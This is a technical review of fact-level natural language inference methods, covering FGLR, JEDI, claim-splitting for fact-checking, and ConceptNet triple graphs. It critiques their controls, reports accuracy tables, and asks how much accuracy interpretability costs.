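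That conclusion doesn't follow, because a score of 33.4 percent shows that training failed. The same network scored over 58 percent with the premise and hypothesis alone, and both were still in its input. If training had worked, the network could at worst have learned to ignore the facts and scored about the same. Since it learned nothing, its score can't show whether the facts were useful.

The model with appended facts might have trained properly if it had started from the weights of the fine-tuned full-text model or used a lower learning rate. FGLR's encoder did both, training at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the full-text model.

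### Better controls

The simplest control is to add the conditioned fact to the end of each test premise and rerun the working full-text model that scores 58.5 percent. This needs no training, because FGLR also receives conditioned facts for the first time at test time. If the full-text model's accuracy rose to about 60.7 percent, the model that writes the facts would explain FGLR's lead. If accuracy stayed at 58.5 percent, the lead would more likely come from judging facts separately. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the unfamiliar input might have caused it.

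A second control would separate the effect of the writer model's strength from the effect of giving it the hypothesis. This requires testing a stronger and a weaker writer, each with and without the hypothesis, and the published results cover only two of these four conditions.

| Writer | Sees only the premise | Also sees the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 58.4 (one list) | No result |
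| text-davinci-003 | No result | 60.7 (one fact added to the text-curie-001 list) |

If lists by text-davinci-003 also raised FGLR to about 60.7 percent, a better model would be enough to produce the gain, and the explanation would be a fair summary of the premise. If only the conditioned fact raised it that far, the gain would depend on knowing the question in advance. Both models are now unavailable, so a new experiment would need two others. It would be affordable, since the GPT-3 facts for the original work cost about 400 dollars.

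It would also help to run FGLR on the conditioned fact alone, without the list, to show how much the other facts contribute. A separate classifier could predict the label from the conditioned fact without the hypothesis, much as Nie and colleagues tested hypotheses without premises. Accuracy well above 33 percent would suggest that the fact's wording reveals the label. Finally, prompting the model that writes the facts to label each pair itself would show how often FGLR gives the same answer.

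### Does splitting help when the writer can't see the evidence?

Fact-checking research offers a partial substitute for these controls. A fact-checking system compares a claim with evidence, much as an NLI model compares a hypothesis with a premise. It usually splits the claim into facts and leaves the evidence whole, the reverse of FGLR. But the model that writes the facts normally sees only the claim, so it can't compare the claim with the evidence before the checker does.

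In *WICE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) collected Wikipedia sentences and the web articles they cite. A GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, split each sentence into an average of three smaller claims. Crowd workers checked the results for 700 sentences and found that 97.7 percent of the smaller claims were correct and that, for 92.3 percent of the sentences, the claims left nothing out.

Kamoi and colleagues then compared the same NLI models with and without splitting claims into smaller ones. They combined the scores of the smaller claims with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. Both models in the table had trained on ANLI. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one.

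| Test data | T5-Large, whole claim | T5-Large, split claim | T5-3B, whole claim | T5-3B, split claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 79.2 | 83.3 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| VitaminC (longest claims) | 80.2 | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| PAWS (longest claims) | 83.7 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| FRANK (news summaries) | 86.7 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

The average gain is about 4 points for T5-Large but just over 1 point for the larger T5-3B. So splitting can raise accuracy even when the model that writes the facts has no access to the evidence, though a stronger model benefits less.

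### When splitting hurts

Splitting a text into claims can lower accuracy when the checker is strong. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested three splitting methods, using GPT-4o-mini to write the claims. VeriScore keeps only claims that someone could verify, Wice is the method of Kamoi and colleagues, and FactScore splits text most finely. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts. Random guessing would score 50 percent. FELM contains longer answers written by ChatGPT.

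| Data | Checker | Whole text | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

FactScore lowers the stronger checker's accuracy by 7 to 9 points on each dataset. There is less evidence that weak checkers gain. AlignScore improves by at most 2.1 points on 382 claims, which could be chance, and its accuracy is still close to guessing.

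Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between easier judgements and additional errors. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity k, where k_o is the complexity of the original text and k_d that of its pieces. Searching for evidence once goes wrong with probability e_r. Splitting the text and searching separately for each piece goes wrong with a higher probability, E. Then

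change in accuracy = A(k_d)(1 − E) − A(k_o)(1 − e_r)

As an invented example, suppose e_r is 5 percent and E is 15 percent. If a weak checker is right 60 percent of the time on whole texts and 80 percent on pieces, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57 to 68 percent. If a strong checker is right 85 percent of the time on whole texts and 90 percent on pieces, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from about 81 to 76.5 percent. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error rates, so the formula explains the pattern but does not predict its size.

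Other tests of capable models gave similar results. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and raised the cost to two to four times as much. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into questions lowered accuracy for models that reason at length, mainly because some questions led the reasoning away from the central point. Similarly, on ANLI, FGLR helps BERT-base and DeBERTa-base but not DeBERTa-large.

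The choice of model to write the facts mattered less in these tests. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-8B, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on WiCE fell by 0.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the splitting method. On a set of political claims, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes did better. This makes it a little more likely that FGLR's extra fact helps because the model that wrote it was given the hypothesis, and not just because that model was stronger. But text-curie-001 is much weaker than either model Hu and colleagues tested, so model strength could still matter.

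Fixing bad splits can also recover much of the lost accuracy. When Hu and colleagues prompted a model to find and correct errors in the pieces FactScore produced, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9 to 67.0 percent, slightly above its 65.3 percent on whole texts. The prompt also let the model leave a text undivided, so some of the gain may have come from splitting less.

### How fine should the facts be?

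Hu and colleagues tested this by joining one to nine single-sentence claims and having GPT-4o split the combined text into a fixed number of pieces. For single sentences, the checker's F1 score fell from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For six-sentence texts, it rose from 0.68 to 0.79 with two pieces, then fell back to 0.68 with nine. The best number of pieces was never higher than the number of sentences.

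The best claim size also depends on the model that checks the claims. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) built claims with known amounts of information. With retrieved evidence, Llama-3-8B was most confident about claims with one piece of information, and a fine-tuned T5-3B about claims with four. They then trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it when the checker became more confident.

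On claims from Perplexity's search assistant, the trained method raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over existing methods. On ChatGPT's claims, it raised the checker's confidence but often lowered accuracy. For ChatGPT claims with four pieces of information, it scored 65.2 percent with retrieved evidence, compared with 84.4 percent for FactScore's prompt. A checker's confidence is therefore an unreliable guide to how finely to split a text.

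Some pieces of information are meaningful only together. A doctor can't interpret a lab result without its normal range, and a recommendation may be right in general but wrong for a particular patient. In *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators grouped 5,755 atomic medical claims into 2,524 "snippets" that keep such information together. Across three datasets, checking snippets found false claims at least as well as checking atomic claims, with 24 to 73 percent fewer calls to the checker. The gains were largest for long answers and strong checkers. In the album example, the date and chart position are likewise useful only in the same fact. A writer could join them by writing longer facts, without seeing the hypothesis.

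Splitting a claim also works better when each smaller claim comes with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) split 399 claims about breaking news into 1,169 smaller ones. Splitting significantly improved Qwen3-14B's accuracy when the model received a few relevant sentences for each smaller claim. When it received the same full evidence for every smaller claim, splitting didn't improve accuracy and often reduced it. But people had chosen the relevant sentences to justify the label they gave each smaller claim, so the evidence may already have contained part of the answer, as FGLR's conditioned fact may.

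## How much depends on training the model on the facts?

An ordinary NLI model that is given single facts scores 3.6 points below the full-text model on ANLI. Training DeBERTa-base to judge single facts raises accuracy by about 3.5 points, which recovers almost all of the loss.

### Dividing the gain

With DeBERTa-base, FGLR scores 5.8 points higher than FactAI. FGLR was trained on facts and also receives the hypothesis-conditioned fact. Stacey and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two advantages.

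| | One list of facts | List and conditioned fact |
|---|---|---|
| No training on facts | 54.9 (FactAI) | 57.4 |
| Training on facts | 58.4 | 60.7 (FGLR) |

Training adds 3.5 points with the plain list and 3.3 points with the conditioned fact. The conditioned fact adds 2.5 points without training and 2.3 with it. The two gains are nearly independent, and training accounts for a little more than half of the combined 5.8-point rise. The rest may come partly from inferences made by the model that wrote the conditioned fact.

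Training on sentences improves accuracy less than training on facts. SenAI, which gives each sentence of the premise to the ordinary model, scores 57.7 percent, and SenLR, which trains on sentences, scores 59.1. The gain of 1.4 points is almost four times its standard error over the ten runs. An ordinary model probably handles a sentence from the premise better than a short generated fact because the sentence is more like its training data.

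| Base model | Full text | SenAI | SenLR | FactAI | FGLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.1 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 50.1 |
| DeBERTa-base | 58.5 | 57.7 | 59.1 | 54.9 | 60.7 |
| DeBERTa-large | 68.1 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 67.7 |

Training on the pieces matters more for stronger models. FactAI is 0.1 points below the full-text model with BERT-base, 3.6 below with DeBERTa-base and 5.9 below with DeBERTa-large. For sentences, training adds nothing with BERT-base, but it adds 1.4 points with DeBERTa-base and 1.9 with DeBERTa-large. Testing a strong model on facts without training it on them would therefore overestimate the accuracy lost to interpretability.

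### How much comes from the architecture?

FGLR also differs from the ordinary model in its output layers and losses, which might help even without facts. To check this, Stacey and colleagues trained the FGLR architecture on the whole premise as a single piece. Taking the maximum over one piece changes nothing, so this leaves one detector for contradiction and one for entailment instead of a single three-way classifier.

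This model scored 59.3 percent, 0.8 points above the ordinary model's 58.5. (The ablation table lists 58.4 for the ordinary model, apparently because of rounding.) The architecture therefore accounts for only a small part of FGLR's score.

It does change the estimate of how much accuracy is lost for interpretability, though. The whole-premise version is a better full-text baseline for FGLR than the ordinary model, because it shares FGLR's architecture and losses as well as its base model.

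| Input to the FGLR architecture | ANLI accuracy (%) | Difference from whole premise |
|---|---|---|
| Whole premise | 59.3 | – |
| Sentences (SenLR) | 59.1 | −0.2 |
| One list of facts | 58.4 | −0.9 |
| Two lists of facts | 59.0 | −0.3 |
| One list and a conditioned fact | 60.7 | +1.4 |

By this measure, facts written without access to the hypothesis lower accuracy by up to 0.9 points, whereas the comparison with the ordinary model suggested almost no loss. FGLR's lead with the conditioned fact shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.4. A difference of 0.9 points is only about 29 test items, so the loss is small and uncertain. The loss is closest to zero with sentences, which don't require a language model to write them.

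### Which loss does the work?

FGLR's accuracy falls from 60.7 to 39.5 percent without the fact loss, which trains the highest score among the facts to match the pair's label. Without the instance loss, which trains a weighted combination of all the facts, accuracy falls only to 60.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance variation between runs.

The fact loss is so important because FGLR's answer depends on whether a score passes 0.5, while the instance loss depends only on the scores' relative sizes. Suppose a list has two facts with contradiction scores of 0.40 and 0.04. Doubling the scores to 0.80 and 0.08 leaves the weights, and so the instance loss, unchanged, but the answer changes to "contradiction" because the first score now passes 0.5. A model trained on the instance loss alone can therefore learn which fact matters most without learning whether that fact is a contradiction.

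### What does training change?

Most of FGLR's advantage comes from telling contradiction and neutral apart. FactAI often answers "contradiction" when a fact is merely about something similar. In one example from Stacey and colleagues, the given fact is that the tennis player Judy Tegart Dalton was runner-up in ten tournaments, and the hypothesis is that she won more than nine titles. The two are compatible, since she could have lost ten finals and won ten others.

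To measure this weakness, the researchers merged neutral and contradiction into a single class, "non-entailment". FactAI then scored 73.7 percent and FGLR 72.3, so their ranking reversed.

If merging the classes left the systems' answers otherwise unchanged, each score rose by the share of items on which the system had confused neutral with contradiction. This was 18.8 percent for FactAI (73.7 − 54.9) and 11.6 percent for FGLR (72.3 − 60.7). FGLR therefore gains 7.2 points over FactAI by confusing these labels less often and loses 1.4 points by making more mistakes about entailment, which gives its 5.8-point lead before merging. Both merged scores are only about 5 to 7 points above what a system would get by always answering "non-entailment", which is about 67 percent because about two thirds of ANLI items are not entailments.

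The fact loss helps explain both results. On neutral and entailment pairs, it lowers the contradiction scores of near misses like the tennis fact. A model trained only on whole passages has rarely seen such facts on their own.

The same loss can cause errors on entailment, because it requires a high score for at least one fact whenever the pair's label is entailment. The training lists contain no conditioned facts, so many of them probably lack a fact that implies the whole hypothesis. In those cases, the loss rewards the model for calling the closest fact an entailment, which would explain why FGLR makes this mistake much more often than FactAI.

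Under FGLR's rules, the reduction in false contradictions matters more, because a single contradiction determines the answer. Akhter and colleagues found a similar pattern in claim checking. When the labels on smaller claims were unreliable, cautious abstentions harmed the final verdict much less than confident mistakes did.

Some of what the model learns carries over to other datasets. The clearest comparison is between the two sentence-based systems, because neither receives a conditioned fact. With DeBERTa-base, training on ANLI sentences raised accuracy on ConTRoL from 50.0 to 53.4 percent and on RTE from 81.7 to 83.7. It lowered accuracy on WNLI from 60.6 to 53.8, but that dataset is too small for the drop to mean much.

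### Can a language model judge facts without this training?

A large language model might not need special training, since it can follow an instruction to compare one fact with one hypothesis. Stacey and colleagues tested this by replacing DeBERTa with GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, and giving it two worked examples. With premises split into facts, it scored 42.8 percent on ANLI. With whole premises, it scored 59.4 percent, but that prompt also had it reason before answering, so the 16.6-point gap doesn't come only from splitting the premise.

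Srikanth and Rudinger's test of six language models is better controlled, although it uses split hypotheses from SNLI, an easier dataset. Each model received the same prompt, with 12 worked examples, for whole pairs and for parts. The researchers also measured logical consistency, the share of pairs for which a model's answer to the whole fits its labels for the parts.

| Model | Accuracy on whole pairs (%) | Accuracy from the parts (%) | Consistency (%) | Consistency when the whole answer is right (%) | Consistency when it is wrong (%) |
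|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 78.9 | 80.9 | 85.9 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.1 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 46.9 |

Accuracy falls by 2.3 to 8.5 points when the answer is derived from the parts instead of the whole pair. GPT-4o mini, the most accurate model on whole pairs, loses the most, and Llama 3 8B ranks second when answers are derived from the parts. Accuracy on whole texts is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will judge facts.

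The parts may be more useful as a check on the whole answer. For Llama 3 70B, the figures in the table imply that the whole answer was wrong in about 42 percent of inconsistent cases and 7 percent of consistent ones. A user could let the model answer from the full text and review only the cases where its labels for the parts disagree. This would keep the full-text accuracy, but the parts would no longer determine the answer.

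Some of the inconsistency comes from the test itself. In one example, the premise describes a man cycling on a paved trail, and the hypothesis says he is riding on the sidewalk. GPT-4o correctly answered "neutral" for the whole pair. It then labeled the part "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk" as not following from the hypothesis, so the test dropped that part. The remaining parts, such as "There is a person riding", were all entailed by the premise, which made GPT-4o look inconsistent. Srikanth and Rudinger note that such stilted sentences are rare in SNLI, and that crowd workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses to express a label strongly, while the parts often express it only weakly.

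They found a larger gap on a related task, in which the model decides whether new evidence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. GPT-4o was right on 92.6 percent of whole items but only 77.2 percent of parts. The parts are harder partly because they have a third possible answer, that the evidence has no effect. Even when GPT-4o misjudged the part that mattered most, it got the whole item right 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing between two answers. It evidently doesn't always base its answer on its judgments of the parts.

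### Do newer models do better?

A direct update of the GPT-3.5-turbo test would have a 2026 model label ANLI facts one at a time. Such results are hard to find, perhaps because developers have moved on to general reasoning benchmarks and now rarely report NLI performance, according to *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026). Tests on related tasks suggest that newer models still lose accuracy when they judge facts in isolation.

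The closest of these, *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026), uses images as premises. It tested two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, without training either on the task. Judging each fact of the hypothesis separately and applying strict rules corrected 468 of 17,901 answers but made 644 correct answers wrong, a net loss of 1.0 percentage point in accuracy. That average understates the problem, because 64 percent of the hypotheses contained only one fact. If the whole net loss fell on hypotheses with more than one fact, their accuracy dropped by about 2.7 points.

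Showing the model all the facts together removed the loss. Accuracy was 75.7 percent, compared with 75.4 for the whole hypothesis. But the model then gave the final label itself, so a reader could no longer derive the answer from separate judgements.

Vethiappan and colleagues also trained a small classifier to weigh 12 predictions, some made from the whole hypothesis and some from its facts. It reached 80.3 percent accuracy without any change to the vision-language models. The facts contributed only a little, since a version that used only whole-hypothesis predictions was 1.3 points less accurate on validation data. The classifier improves accuracy, but its decisions, like those of the vision-language models, are hard to interpret.

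Text-only tests show mixed results. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite judge how well a reference text supports an answer. Splitting the answer into claims raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.3 points on questions from TruthfulQA, where the bad answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, but lowered it by 7.3 to 15.5 points on ASQA.

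The ASQA result has more to do with what the label measures than with how well the models judge facts. The incomplete answers contain only half of the correct information, but a judge that checks each of their claims finds nothing wrong. When Zhang had three of the models split the reference into claims instead and look for each one in the answer, accuracy was 12.5 to 21.3 points higher than with an unsplit judgement. All these tests used a single prompt for the whole task and let the model choose the final label, so they don't show how newer models would perform under FGLR's strict rules.

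High accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency in newer models either. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on families of questions, each containing several versions of the same logical question. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3 percent of families. Reasoning before answering raised its consistency to 85.4 percent. The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6 percent of families with or without reasoning, while o4-mini reached 96.9 percent. Reasoning might also help a model judge facts, but this benchmark doesn't test that.

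### Training on labelled facts

FGLR learns from labels for whole pairs. Huang took a more direct approach and created a label for every fact. Huang first tested four existing NLI models on SNLI, with the hypotheses split into facts. Strict rules lowered their accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

That loss looks small because only 1,057 of the 9,824 hypotheses (11 percent) contained more than one fact. If accuracy on the single-fact hypotheses was the same either way, the loss on the rest was about 6 to 7 points, similar to what GPT-4o lost in the test by Srikanth and Rudinger.

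Huang then built Atomic-SNLI, a training set of 625,281 premise–fact pairs. Facts from entailed hypotheses kept the label "entailment". Huang took facts from other SNLI pairs to get more neutral examples, and used Qwen3-32B to make small changes to entailed facts to get more contradictions. Existing NLI models then filtered the results. For example, an entailment was kept only if one of these models gave it a probability above 0.5. This filtering removes many errors, but also correct examples that the filtering model gets wrong, which are the ones a new model is most likely to learn something from.

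The table compares models trained on Atomic-SNLI with the same models trained on ordinary SNLI. Both judge the hypothesis fact by fact.

| Model | Two facts (881 items) | Three facts (149 items) | Four facts (25 items) | All three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | +1.7 | +10.1 | −16.0 | +2.5 |
| ELECTRA-small | +1.5 | +8.1 | −12.0 | +2.1 |
| BERT-base | +0.5 | +7.4 | −24.0 | +0.9 |

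The 10-point gain on three-fact hypotheses represents 15 items, and the 16-point loss on four-fact hypotheses represents 4. The last column pools the groups, which gives a less noisy estimate. Overall, training on facts improved all three models by only 1 to 2.5 points.

### Strict rules or summed probabilities?

These gains also depend on Huang's softer method, which replaces strict rules with a sum of each label's probabilities over the facts. Suppose a hypothesis has three facts, all true, and a model gives them entailment probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and contradiction probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.6. Strict rules wrongly give "contradiction" because of the third fact. The softer method correctly gives "entailment", because the entailment probabilities sum to 2.1 and the contradiction probabilities to 0.7.

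The same arithmetic can make the model miss a real contradiction. If the third fact were false and the model had judged it correctly, entailment would still have the higher sum. In the lawn-mower example, the premise entails four parts of the hypothesis and contradicts two, so a model equally confident about each part would wrongly answer "entailment".

On the SNLI test set, summing did better than the other method, but judging the whole hypothesis at once did best. The table gives accuracy for DeBERTa-v3-xsmall.

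| Facts in the hypothesis | Strict rules | Summed probabilities | Whole hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| 2 | 77.1 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 89.3 |
| 4 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 |

(A separate comparison by Huang credits the same model and method with 86.6 percent on three facts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even that score is below 89.3.)

Performance drops most on entailment. Of the 29 three-fact hypotheses that the premise entails, strict rules recognised 6, summing recognised 13 and the whole-hypothesis model recognised 20. The need to judge all three facts correctly explains only part of this gap. The model recognised 90.6 percent of entailed hypotheses with one fact, so it would get three independent judgements of the same difficulty right about 74 percent of the time, far more often than 6 out of 29. Facts cut from a longer hypothesis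 must be harder to judge, or some must have lost their meaning when the hypothesis was split.

Training a model through the rules may work better than training it on separate facts and applying the rules afterwards. Strict rules lowered the Atomic-SNLI model's accuracy by 1.2 points on the whole SNLI test set, although only about a tenth of the hypotheses had more than one fact. SLR-NLI also applies strict rules to split SNLI hypotheses, but its losses train the scores that those rules use, and its accuracy was only 0.44 points below BERT's. The two systems use different base models and split hypotheses differently, so a fair test would train one model both ways on the same facts.

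## What if the facts are copied from the text or turned into a graph?

A system that copies its facts word for word from the premise scores 2.5 points lower on ANLI than the same transformer given the full text. A system that turns both texts into a graph loses 9 to 14 points, depending on the round. Both designs restrict FGLR's free-form fact generator, which can invent details or do part of the inference itself.

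### Marking facts in the premise

JEDI (Joint Encoder for Decomposition and Inference), a system by Popovič and Färber, copies its facts by marking spans of the premise instead of having a language model rewrite them. For the *Ottawa Sun* passage, one span is "It is published by Sun Media". JEDI can't turn the publisher into "Sun Media Toronto", as GPT-3 did, because it can only select words already in the premise. It also takes less compute than FGLR, because it finds and labels all its spans in a single pass through DeBERTa.

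Training JEDI requires examples that show where the facts are, and ANLI has none. Popovič and Färber created them with the help of language models:

1. Qwen2.5-32B received a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and highlighted the words that support or contradict the hypothesis. In the prompt's worked example, the hypothesis is that a trolleybus system has over two urban routes, and the highlighted words give the number as four.
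2. The researchers trained a DeBERTa model on these highlights. It labels each token of the premise (a word or part of one) as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it or neither.
3. They gave this token classifier GPT-3's facts from the FGLR experiments, one at a time, as hypotheses. The words it marked as support became that fact's span. If it marked nothing, they discarded the fact, since GPT-3 might have invented it.

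JEDI therefore runs without a large language model but was trained on the output of two. Popovič and Färber checked Qwen's highlights against 100 pairs they had annotated by hand. On average, the words that both Qwen and the researchers marked made up 69 percent of the words that either marked. No model they tried matched the human highlights exactly in more than about 30 percent of cases. They also used hand-annotated pairs to choose among 15 models and 20 prompts, so 69 percent is probably a little too high.

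### From spans to a label

DeBERTa reads the premise and hypothesis together and produces a vector for each token. JEDI then works in four steps:

1. An overall classifier labels the whole pair. If the label is neutral, JEDI returns "neutral" and stops.
2. Otherwise, JEDI scores each token of the premise as a possible start of a fact, pairs the likely starts with possible ends, and keeps the pairs that score well as complete facts.
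3. It labels each of these spans as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or neutral.
4. It returns "entailment" or "contradiction" only if the overall classifier and at least one span agree on that label.

If g is the overall label and s_1 to s_m are the labels of the spans, then

answer = g if some s_i = g, and neutral otherwise

If JEDI labels the span about the 1988 purchase a contradiction, its final answer is "contradiction" only if the overall classifier has already predicted that label, whereas FGLR predicts contradiction whenever it labels at least one fact that way.

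JEDI's training follows FGLR's rules, except that its training data already mark which facts determine the label, which FGLR has to learn. On an entailment pair, for example, spans that contain highlighted words get the target "entailment" and all others get "neutral".

### How accurate is JEDI?

The table compares the systems with DeBERTa-large as the base model. The scores are averages over ten runs, except those for HANS, which come from the models with the best ANLI validation scores.

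| System | ANLI | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 68.1 | 56.0 | 90.4 | 68.9 | 79.1 |
| JEDI | 65.6 | 54.3 | 87.7 | 73.7 | 76.9 |
| JEDI, sentence version | 67.9 | 57.6 | 90.6 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| FGLR | 67.7 | 52.7 | 82.0 | 77.0 | – |
| Token classifier | 65.8 | 46.3 | 88.8 | 65.3 | 33.0 |

JEDI loses 2.5 points on ANLI, or about 80 test items. FGLR loses only 0.4 points, but it also receives a hypothesis-conditioned fact. The comparison without that fact is available only for DeBERTa-base, where JEDI scores 57.0 percent, FGLR 58.4 and the full-text model 58.5. Copying facts therefore seems to reduce accuracy by a point or so more than having a weak language model rewrite them.

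JEDI does better than FGLR on ConTRoL and RTE. One likely reason is that DeBERTa reads the whole premise before JEDI labels a span, so JEDI can use context that is missing from FGLR's separate facts.

The sentence version labels whole sentences instead of learning where facts begin and end, so its explanations are coarser. It comes within 0.2 points of the full-text model on ANLI and slightly beats it on ConTRoL and RTE. SenLR, the sentence-based counterpart of FGLR, also stayed close to full-text accuracy, so two quite different systems lose almost no accuracy by using sentences.

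On HANS, JEDI scores 76.9 percent, far above the token classifier's 33.0 percent, which is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Popovič and Färber take the results as evidence that JEDI relies less on shallow cues such as word overlap. But the full-text model scores 79.1 percent, so the results are stronger evidence against the token classifier than for fact spans.

The sentence version beats the full-text model on HANS by 4 points. HANS premises are single sentences, so splitting can't explain the gain. Requiring two classifiers to agree might help, since the usual mistake on HANS is to answer "entailment" too readily. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found that an ordinary BERT-base gave that answer for 94.7 percent of HANS pairs. However, JEDI has the same double check and gains nothing from it. Each score also comes from one trained model, so chance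 could account for some of the difference.

### Does every prediction trace to a span?

Popovič and Färber describe JEDI as faithfully interpretable because any prediction can be traced to a specific span, but their own ablation makes that description hard to accept.

| Version of JEDI (DeBERTa-large) | ANLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 65.6 | 76.9 |
| Overall classifier only | 68.2 | 80.1 |
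| Spans only | 59.7 | 73.3 |

The overall classifier is an ordinary black-box model that reads the full text and is just as accurate as the standard DeBERTa-large. Under JEDI's rules, the spans can change its answer from "entailment" to "neutral" but not to "contradiction", and they can't correct a pair that it wrongly called neutral.

This veto lowers accuracy on ANLI, where the overall classifier alone is 2.6 points more accurate than the complete system. If the two versions differ only in whether the veto applies, the veto makes about 83 more answers wrong than it corrects.

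When JEDI's overall classifier chooses "neutral", the system stops before looking for any spans, so the user gets a black-box prediction. FGLR's "neutral" answers also have no span behind them, but FGLR at least judges every fact first.

JEDI answers "entailment" or "contradiction" only when there is a matching span, but the classifier that produced the label may have based it on something else.

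In JEDI, the spans determine the answer only in the spans-only version, which scores 8.4 points below the full-text model. That is a better estimate than 2.5 points of how much accuracy this design loses for interpretability. It may still be too high, because another way of training the spans could work better. SLR-NLI, whose spans do determine the answer, scores 64.1 percent with the same base model. Without the overall classifier, JEDI also loses a safeguard against single false contradictions.

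Even the spans-only version isn't atomic inference as Stacey and colleagues define it, because they exclude methods in which the prediction for one atom has access to other parts of the input. JEDI's vector for a span comes from an encoder that processes the whole premise, and the span classifier also receives the same summary vector of the whole pair that the overall classifier uses. This helps with spans such as "until it was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988", where the encoder can use an earlier sentence to identify what "it" refers to. But the label on a span can then depend on words outside it, which is a form of leakage that the user has no way to detect.

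*This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises a related warning by Jacovi and Goldberg about "Trojan explanations", in which the part of a system meant to select evidence has in effect already chosen the answer and selects words that signal it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest classifying from the full text first, then adding words to the explanation until those words alone lead to the same answer.

JEDI follows much the same order, but it never checks the span in isolation. Popovič and Färber don't report a simple test of this, which would be to encode each deciding span with the hypothesis but without the rest of the premise, then count how often the label stays the same.

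### Turning both texts into triples

Boufouss and colleagues avoid the problem of a classifier that has already read everything by never showing it the text. Their system has four stages:

1. A small language model splits the premise and the hypothesis into atomic propositions, which are short statements with one piece of information each and no pronouns.
2. Qwen3.5-9B turns each proposition into triples of subject, relation and object. The relation must be one of 28 from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge.
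3. A program retrieves ConceptNet triples that link words in the premise to words in the hypothesis, along with a few facts about each word.
4. Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned on the task, receives all the triples as a list and predicts the label.

The software blocks any relation outside the 28 while Qwen3.5-9B is writing, but it doesn't restrict the words at either end of a triple, so the model can still invent things. With an early version of the prompt, some triples gave a number to plain plurals such as "the sisters", and others confused who did something with whom it was done to. Boufouss and colleagues found these errors by having language models review 36 items, and added rules to prevent them.

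Other rules ensure that the same fact is written the same way in both graphs. For example, "The book was written" and "someone wrote the book" both become the triple "book ReceivesAction write". Without such rules, the premise and hypothesis could agree while their triples had nothing in common.

### The girls in the park

In the worked example by Boufouss and colleagues, two young girls play soccer in a park while their coach watches. The hypothesis is that the children are outdoors. The classifier receives twelve triples.

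| Source | Triple | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | girl IsA child | Girls are children |
| ConceptNet | park AtLocation outdoors | Parks are outdoors |
| ConceptNet | soccer AtLocation park | People play soccer in parks |
| Premise | girl HasProperty two | There are two girls |
| Premise | girl HasProperty young | They are young |
| Premise | girl CapableOf play | They are playing |
| Premise | soccer ReceivesAction play | The game is soccer |
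| Premise | play AtLocation park | The playing happens in a park |
| Premise | coach CapableOf watch | A coach is watching |
| Premise | girl ReceivesAction watch | The coach is watching the girls |
| Premise | girl HasA coach | The coach is theirs |
| Hypothesis | child AtLocation outdoors | The children are outdoors |

The words "child" and "outdoors" don't appear in the premise's triples, so a reader needs ConceptNet to connect the two texts. The girls are playing, the playing happens in a park, parks are outdoors and girls are children, so the children are outdoors. The classifier correctly predicts "entailment".

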